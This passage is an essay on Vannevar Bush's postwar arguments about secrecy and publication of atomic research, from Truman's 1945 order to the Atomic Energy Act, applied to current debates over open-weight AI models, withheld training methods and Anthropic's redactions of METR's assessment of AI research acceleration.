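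Bush also commented that a sudden strike would not prevent retaliation if the victim had stored its own weapons safely underground. He thought the most likely case, which Shurcliff had not discussed, was two nations with ample hidden stocks. Here Bush relied on deterrence for security, and deterrence does not require a country to stay ahead in research.

### Truman's order and the advice of autumn 1945

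On 15 August 1945, three days after the release of the Smyth Report, Truman sent an order to Bush, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the heads of the State, War and Navy Departments. They were to prevent the release of any information about the "development, design or production of the atomic bomb", or about its use in warfare, unless Truman approved each release himself. The Joint Chiefs quoted the order in a memorandum of early 1946.

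The order did not mention nuclear physics in general or OSRD's other research, and it was addressed to officials rather than private citizens. But "development" was a broad word that could cover much of the physics project scientists had done. On 30 August Truman relaxed the order. The War Department could now name the people and organizations involved, describe their work in general terms, and release information of general interest that it considered harmless. Its rules still prohibited releasing anything of value to a foreign government that such a government "could not easily obtain without recourse to espionage". Much more could have been released under Bush's argument about rediscovery.

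Truman's cabinet discussed the subject on 21 September. According to the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), Stimson said that the United States had no secret to give away because "the secret will give itself away". Fred Vinson, the Treasury Secretary, feared that the country would give everything and receive nothing. Truman replied that they were considering exchanging scientific, not industrial, knowledge. Abe Fortas, of the Interior Department, questioned that distinction, saying that the secret of the bomb would not keep long once industry used atomic energy.

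Bush advised Truman that month that "a secret race on atomic bombs can lead to a very unhappy world". He had raised the same fear with Stimson a year before. On 5 November he gave Byrnes a much more detailed plan, which Zaidi and Dafoe summarize. A United Nations agency would first spread scientific information and give scientists free access to basic research. The United Nations would then set up inspections, while governments gradually exchanged information on raw materials and factories. Eventually they would share even the most secret practical knowledge, for commercial use only. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

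In 1944 Bush had wanted to keep manufacturing details secret. He was now prepared to share them if inspection worked, so science and manufacture differed only in when they would be shared. As an early gesture of good will, the *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, by Bush and Groves, also proposed that the United States keep making explosive material but store it in bars instead of assembling it into bombs, and later invite international inspectors to check. This would prevent a surprise American attack, but would cause some delay if the country needed the bombs.

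On 15 November Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada issued the Agreed Declaration (Truman Library, 1945). A photograph in the Truman Library shows Bush standing behind them after they signed it. The declaration follows much of his plan. The leaders offered to exchange basic scientific information and scientists with any nation that would fully reciprocate. They also called for a United Nations commission that would propose inspections and work in stages, starting with scientific exchange and going on to raw materials.

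They were more guarded about industrial information, because making a bomb depends largely on the same methods as industrial atomic power. They would share it "just as soon as effective enforceable safeguards" against destructive use could be devised. Fortas had raised the same problem of overlapping methods in September. Because of this overlap, the commercial benefits that might have attracted other countries to the plan would come only after they accepted inspection.

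The Joint Chiefs soon interpreted the declaration narrowly. They agreed with Bush that the "secret" was mainly scientific, industrial and engineering know-how. Because scientists would take that know-how with them, the Chiefs opposed exchanging any significant number who knew how to produce or use the material until there was definite progress on safeguards. They also opposed any exchange of information on raw materials for the time being, although this was the declaration's second stage.

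Byrnes had his own doubts about inspection. In October he had pointed out that American representatives could barely get around in Romania and Bulgaria, and that conditions in the Soviet Union would be worse. Oppenheimer finally admitted to him that the situation was "pretty bad", according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945). Byrnes still took a modified version of Bush's plan to Moscow in December, and Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission.

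The American proposal changed again the next spring. The Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* traces the basic philosophy of the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 to Bush and Conant's paper. But Oppenheimer and the report's other authors thought inspection alone could not work, and wanted an international authority to run all dangerous atomic activities. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a harsher version in June, and the negotiations had failed by the end of the year. No government therefore tried Bush's proposal to combine scientific interchange with inspection.

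### The May–Johnson bill

While Bush was advising Byrnes to share the science, he also supported a strict law at home. The May–Johnson bill, which the War Department backed, proposed a powerful commission to control atomic energy. Bush was familiar with the subject before it reached Congress. According to the Atomic Archive's *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945), he attended a session on 19 July with Groves and the two lawyers who drafted the bill, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury.

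Andrew May, who chaired the House committee considering the bill, allowed only one day of public hearings, on 9 October. Bush testified, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Bush, Groves and Conant told the House that the commission needed its sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent misuse of atomic power.

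Many scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory and at Oak Ridge objected to the bill. They had tolerated military control of nuclear research during the war but thought scientists should now be able to exchange information freely again. They particularly disliked the penalties for security violations, which went up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Time reported that these critics thought the bill reflected an Army view of the atom as primarily a weapon. A newspaper report of 19 October in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy* describes a group of them attacking the bill, and its headline warned that keeping the secret would lead to "suspicion and fear". Bush had given Stimson much the same warning about an Anglo-American monopoly.

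Oppenheimer supported the bill without enthusiasm. He accepted that some secrecy was necessary but, Time reported, told Congress that physics depended on gossip among scientists. Robert Patterson, who had succeeded Stimson as Secretary of War, dismissed the bill's opponents at the October meeting with Byrnes as "smaller fry" who did not know what they wanted, and said that experienced men like Bush and Conant were "all right".

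Bush's support for the bill was consistent with his basic position, because he had never wanted to publish the details of weapons. A strong civilian commission could also suit his views on how to run research. According to the National Academies Press, he wanted Congress to fund research agencies directly and no organization with other duties to control them, and he hoped to build the atomic commission on those principles.

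The conflict was over how the law would work. A physicist who risked ten years in prison would hesitate to publish, or even discuss, a finding near the boundary between science and weapons. Bush had complained in July that restrictions slowed research, yet he was now willing to let the commission set that boundary. He seems to have trusted sensible commissioners to protect scientific exchange. The younger scientists had spent the war under Groves's compartmentalization and had less reason for such trust.

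### The Tolman committee and Restricted Data

As the legislation stalled, Groves needed a temporary system for deciding which wartime research to release. He turned to Oppenheimer, and this eventually led to a committee of leading scientists under Tolman, including Oppenheimer, Compton and Lawrence. They met for several days in Tolman's office in Pasadena and reported in November 1945. According to Wellerstein, they recommended declassifying individual documents rather than whole concepts, and they recognized degrees of danger, whereas the wartime rules had divided information only into safe and dangerous. Their report became the basis for later nuclear declassification policy. It also gave working scientists a large part in setting the rules, as Bush had wanted for wartime research in general.

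Truman withdrew his support from the May–Johnson bill late in 1945. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute. In its original form, it allowed anyone to circulate "basic scientific information" freely and restricted only related technical information, which came close to writing Bush's distinction into law. Groves complained that its security provisions were weak, according to the Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*. Early in 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Congress rewrote the section on information.

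The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, created the category of Restricted Data for all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power. This data was secret from the moment it existed, even if nobody had marked it, and stayed secret until the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would not harm national security. The maximum penalty for disclosing it with intent to injure the United States was death, whereas the penalty that had outraged scientists the previous autumn was ten years in prison.

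The Act thus reversed the default that Bush had recommended for wartime research. It directed the Commission to encourage the spread of scientific information but dropped McMahon's explicit freedom for basic science. It also barred exchanges with other countries on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, which wrote one of the Agreed Declaration's conditions into American law.

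### The Soviet test of August 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years after the first American test. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the test surprised most American intelligence and military planners. Officials had received a wide range of estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* reported one from the scientists, industrialists and officers closest to the project.

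| Estimate | Years the Soviet Union would need | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | 3–4 | 1947–1948 |
| Groves, 1945 | 20 | 1965 |
| Experts cited by Patterson, September 1945 | 4–20 | 1949–1965 |
| Project scientists, October 1945 | 5–15 | 1950–1960 |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff, early 1946 | 5–7 with foreign equipment, 15–20 without | 1951–1953 or 1961–1966 |

Bush and Conant's estimate was nearly right, and almost exact if counted from the first American test. But the first Soviet bomb closely followed the design that the spies Fuchs and Hall had passed on, so the four-year interval doesn't show how quickly Soviet scientists would have built one on their own.

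The espionage did more damage to Bush's policy than to his case for publishing science. In his note on Shurcliff's memorandum, he had said that weapon details would not inevitably be transmitted, but those were the details that leaked. Shurcliff had also been too optimistic about keeping them secret, but he was right that design information alone was not enough to make a weapon. As Wellerstein points out, the Soviet Union needed a tremendous effort to turn its detailed information into a bomb, and information was not the main factor determining when it succeeded. Soviet industry still had to obtain uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium.

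Later history also gives some support to Shurcliff's point about smaller countries. By the end of 1964, almost twenty years after the Smyth Report, only Britain, France and China had joined the two superpowers in testing a bomb. Secrecy may have contributed, but so did the cost of the factories and the difficulty of obtaining materials.

Bush published *Modern Arms and Free Men* a few weeks after Truman announced the Soviet test. He argued that democracies would do better than dictatorships at science in the long run, because science depends on free criticism that dictators cannot tolerate. His 1945 report had given no reason to expect Americans to make more of a published finding than their rivals would, and this argument supplied one. It also gave him another reason to limit secrecy at home, since secrecy prevents scientists from criticizing one another's work. The Soviet bomb was awkward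 evidence for this view, but it shows little about which system would be better at discovering something new, because it was a copy of a weapon that already worked and required money, labour and materials more than original research.

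## Bush's arguments in the debate over open AI research

Bush was writing about research that the American government had paid for and classified. Private companies now do most of the leading research on artificial intelligence (AI), and they choose what to publish. An AI model's abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets by training it on large amounts of data. A developer can publish a paper about its methods and keep the weights private. It can also release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep the weights private and sell access to the models over the internet.

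### Comparisons with Bush and the bomb

In his *Letter to Michael Kratsios* (2025), Trump invoked Roosevelt's letter to Bush and gave a similar task to Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The first of Roosevelt's four questions was about releasing wartime research. Trump's three questions were about keeping the country's technological lead, revitalizing its research and spreading the benefits. He left out Roosevelt's first question and mentioned "sharing scientific research" only in passing. Kratsios replied in July 2026 with the report *Science: A New Golden Age*. Its four main themes, as listed in the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026), do not include declassification. Roosevelt could order the release of findings that his own government held, but a president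 has no such authority over the methods that AI companies keep secret.

*It is time for a New Deal for mathematics* (2026) compares Bush's postwar system with today's private AI laboratories and calls the AI industry a direct outcome of that system. It is about money and ownership rather than secrecy. Senator Kilgore of West Virginia wanted the government to own any patent from research it funded. Bush opposed him and won. The dispute has some bearing on openness, because the owner of a result usually decides what happens to it. But a patent requires its owner to publish the invention, whereas an AI company can keep a method secret.

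Other writers look to the atomic bomb for lessons about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 such works and found that they disagree about secrecy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) announced one of them, Katja Grace's study of Leo Szilard's efforts to keep fission research secret. Grace concluded that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* recounts the same episode to argue that American AI laboratories should guard their work much more closely. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls the Atomic Energy Act, which reversed Bush's preference for release, "a ready precedent" for controlling sensitive AI research, including research done outside government.

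Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI has uses across the economy, that private companies develop it, and that it is digital and hard to detect. Hatz replies that such differences can make the comparison useful, because they show where a nuclear policy would fail if applied to AI. Bush's arguments can be tested the same way, by asking whether the conditions they relied on hold for AI.

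### How soon rivals catch up

Bush expected foreign scientists to rediscover American secrets "in time". In AI, the delay before open-weight models match closed ones is easier to measure, because researchers can run both on the same tests. None of the people who measure this delay draw a comparison with Bush.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open-weight model's score on a general index and found the first day that a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, against 368 for the leading closed model. Other measurements give somewhat longer delays. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks models can complete, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared their cybersecurity skill.

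| What the measurement compares | Source | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model | Raschka | 93 days |
| General ability, best American open-weight model | Raschka | 177 days |
| Length of task | Mozilla | About 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity | Barry | 6–7 months |

These figures are approximate. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true delay longer. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging models from different years by a single set of tests, because every test reflects the period in which it was made.

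The delay also doesn't measure how quickly a rival would rediscover a method without help, because developers read one another's papers and can train models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation). The four-year Soviet interval has the same limitation, since the Soviets had help from espionage.

Atomic history suggests that the time it takes to find an idea depends heavily on the idea. Ord (2022), writing with AI in mind, gives two examples in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. Within about a week of hearing the news of fission in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction. But the American programme overlooked the need for fast neutrons in a uranium bomb for two years, until British scientists pointed it out, and German scientists seem never to have considered a fast-neutron bomb. An average delay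 for AI models could obscure a similar difference between methods that any competent laboratory would find and a few that it would miss.

A lead of a few months is worth protecting commercially. Cloutier and colleagues describe the fear that cheap open models which stay close enough to the leaders would turn AI models into a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading companies' profit margins. The safety case for protecting a lead is less clear. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which makes its own comparison with the Manhattan Project, cites a model of technological races in which a large lead lets the front runner spend more on safety. Ord doubts that a developer could count on such a lead. He estimates that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak within roughly two months to two years. He therefore wants safety research to proceed alongside capability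 research instead of waiting until the end.

A lead of only six months can still help if defenders use it to find and repair software flaws before attackers can run an equally skilled model on their own machines. After that, Shurcliff's objection that even an obsolete bomb can destroy a city also applies to AI, because a model good enough to help with a serious attack stays good enough after better ones appear.

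### Openness and the pace of progress

Bush also argued that secrecy slows the country that practises it. Supporters of open-weight models say much the same today, without citing him. In an August open letter, Microsoft (2026) argued that open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities, while reliance on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* makes the economic argument that more people find uses for a model when its weights are open. A model needs surrounding software, called a harness, to do a particular job such as writing code. Anyone can build a harness for an open-weight model, while the owner of a closed model will build only a few.

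Opponents reply that openness also helps rivals. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which favours open models, describes how more American policymakers came to see openness as a cheap way for adversaries to advance after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Bush did not answer this objection in his 1945 report.

The objection applies differently now because China has the best open-weight model, about three months ahead of the best American one. American developers can therefore benefit from other countries' openness. Brookings opposes a ban on Chinese open-weight models, arguing that it would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

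Companies have been publishing less about their methods. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) attributes this to commercial interests, and suggests that governments and developers may also need to restrict the most dangerous findings to prevent misuse. But restricting publication can itself reveal secret work. Ord recounts that Soviet scientists realized in 1940 that the United States must be working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists were disappearing from the journals.

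The companies that publish least aren't falling behind, but this doesn't refute Bush's view that secrecy slows research. On 1 September 2026, the four highest-ranked models on the index that Mozilla used were closed, and the next four were open-weight. A closed laboratory can read everything its open rivals publish without publishing its own work, so its success doesn't show that research would advance as fast if every laboratory kept its work secret. Bush was worried about secrecy that cut all the groups off from one another.

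Mozilla's figures on the speed of progress are equally hard to interpret. The length of task that open-weight models can complete has doubled every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. Sharing may explain some of the difference, but it is also easier to do something once others have shown that it is possible.

### Papers and weights

Bush's distinction between science and weapons seems to imply that AI developers should publish their papers but withhold their models' weights. Weights are closer to a finished weapon than to a blueprint. Soviet engineers with a stolen design still had to build the bomb. Someone who downloads a model can run it the same day, although the largest models need expensive computers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that a developer cannot recall weights after release, and that users can get around the built-in safeguards by training the model further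 or wording their requests cleverly.

Scientists can also use a model's weights to study how it behaves, which Microsoft cites in its letter as one of the main benefits of release. The radar-absorbing material that MIT's laboratory left out of its published series was a similar case, but the science and the device are even harder to separate in AI because researchers want to examine the same object that an attacker would want to use.

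Papers can also be dangerous, since *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that a secret about algorithms could let someone train a powerful model with far fewer resources. The value of such a secret depends on what limits progress. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* discusses the scaling hypothesis, the view that existing techniques will eventually produce transformative AI if developers make the models large enough. If that view is right, the main obstacles are computing power and money, so an abstract idea helps a rival little. Otherwise, one idea about algorithms might be as valuable as the implosion design was to Soviet physicists. In either case, some knowledge is hard to pass on, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which problems are worth pursuing.

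The same work draws a lesson from the Anglo-American attempt to corner the world's uranium. Spies undermined the attempt by telling the Soviet Union about plutonium, which could be made from the low-grade ore the Soviets had. Limits on information and materials may therefore work best together, and for AI the materials would include advanced computer chips.

AI companies often do the reverse of what Bush recommended. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The developers released working models but withheld part of what another laboratory would need to understand or repeat the work. A public consortium in Switzerland has released more, publishing the weights, data and training code of its national model. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* calls for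 truly open-source models for science and society.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that openness is "neither all or nothing", and that the law should treat each component of an AI system separately. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that the degree of openness should depend on a rigorous assessment of risk, but finds that developers have no common standard for deciding when to release a model. Smyth's editors did share one set of rules, though the rules were hard to apply.

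### What the public can check

A dispute over AI in late 2026 raised one of the questions behind the Smyth Report: how much citizens need to know. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined whether Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was using AI to speed up its own research. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data but kept the right to redact anything not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

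In November METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from AI. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

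METR handled its omissions better than Smyth, who had not marked his. It described the important redactions and listed evidence that it could and could not discuss. But METR's readers must take its judgement largely on trust, whereas readers of the Smyth Report could check the physics for themselves. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

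Interpretation mattered in a second assessment published the same day. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) refused for the company on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote that the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted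 that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that a committee of Parliament could still be shown it in confidence.

Anthropic's reason resembles Groves's test for the Smyth Report, which was how much effort a disclosure would save a rival. It is partly persuasive. If AI research is accelerating dangerously, publishing the methods responsible could make matters worse. And if progress has doubled in speed, a three-month lead now covers as much ground as a six-month lead did. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's business, so outsiders cannot tell how much safety motivated them. The argument is weaker against Byrne's second request, because a parliamentary committee does not build AI models. The remaining risk is that someone who sees the report will leak it.

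Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's warning, drawn from the early nuclear period, that secrecy can also damage deliberation within organizations and undermine the trust that cooperation requires.

### Who decides on release

Bush proposed a board on which scientists and military officers would judge together what to release. AI developers usually make this decision alone. METR could reveal that Anthropic had redacted evidence but could not overrule the redactions.

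Governments have some influence. The British government said in a minister's written answer of 3 December, the UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), that its AI Security Institute continued to test the world's most capable models before their deployment. The member who asked the question had mentioned Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next leading model and proposals to let the American government temporarily halt the development of advanced AI, but the minister's answer did not discuss either. Byrne's committee had asked whether companies should decide for themselves when a model is powerful enough to need independent testing, or whether the law should require such testing, according to UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026).

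Bush had also wanted a uniform release policy, partly so that scientists would get fair credit. AI needs one for a more serious reason, since one developer's release can undo everyone else's restraint. In 1939, for example, as Ord recounts, Szilard persuaded Fermi in New York to keep quiet about the chain reaction but could not persuade Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, which published in March and April. A week after the second article, German officials held a secret meeting on fission. A purely American board would face the same problem with open-weight models, because it would have no authority over the Chinese company that makes the best of them.

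A board modelled on Bush's would also need different legal powers, because his was meant to deal with research that the government already controlled. Stopping a private company from publishing a paper would restrict speech, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* accepts that any scheme for classifying AI research or approving models must conform to the law. A power to block publication would also not help Byrne, who wants to see evidence that a company prefers to keep private. That would require a power to compel disclosure, which Bush never had to ask for because the Army, the Navy and OSRD already had the reports in their files.
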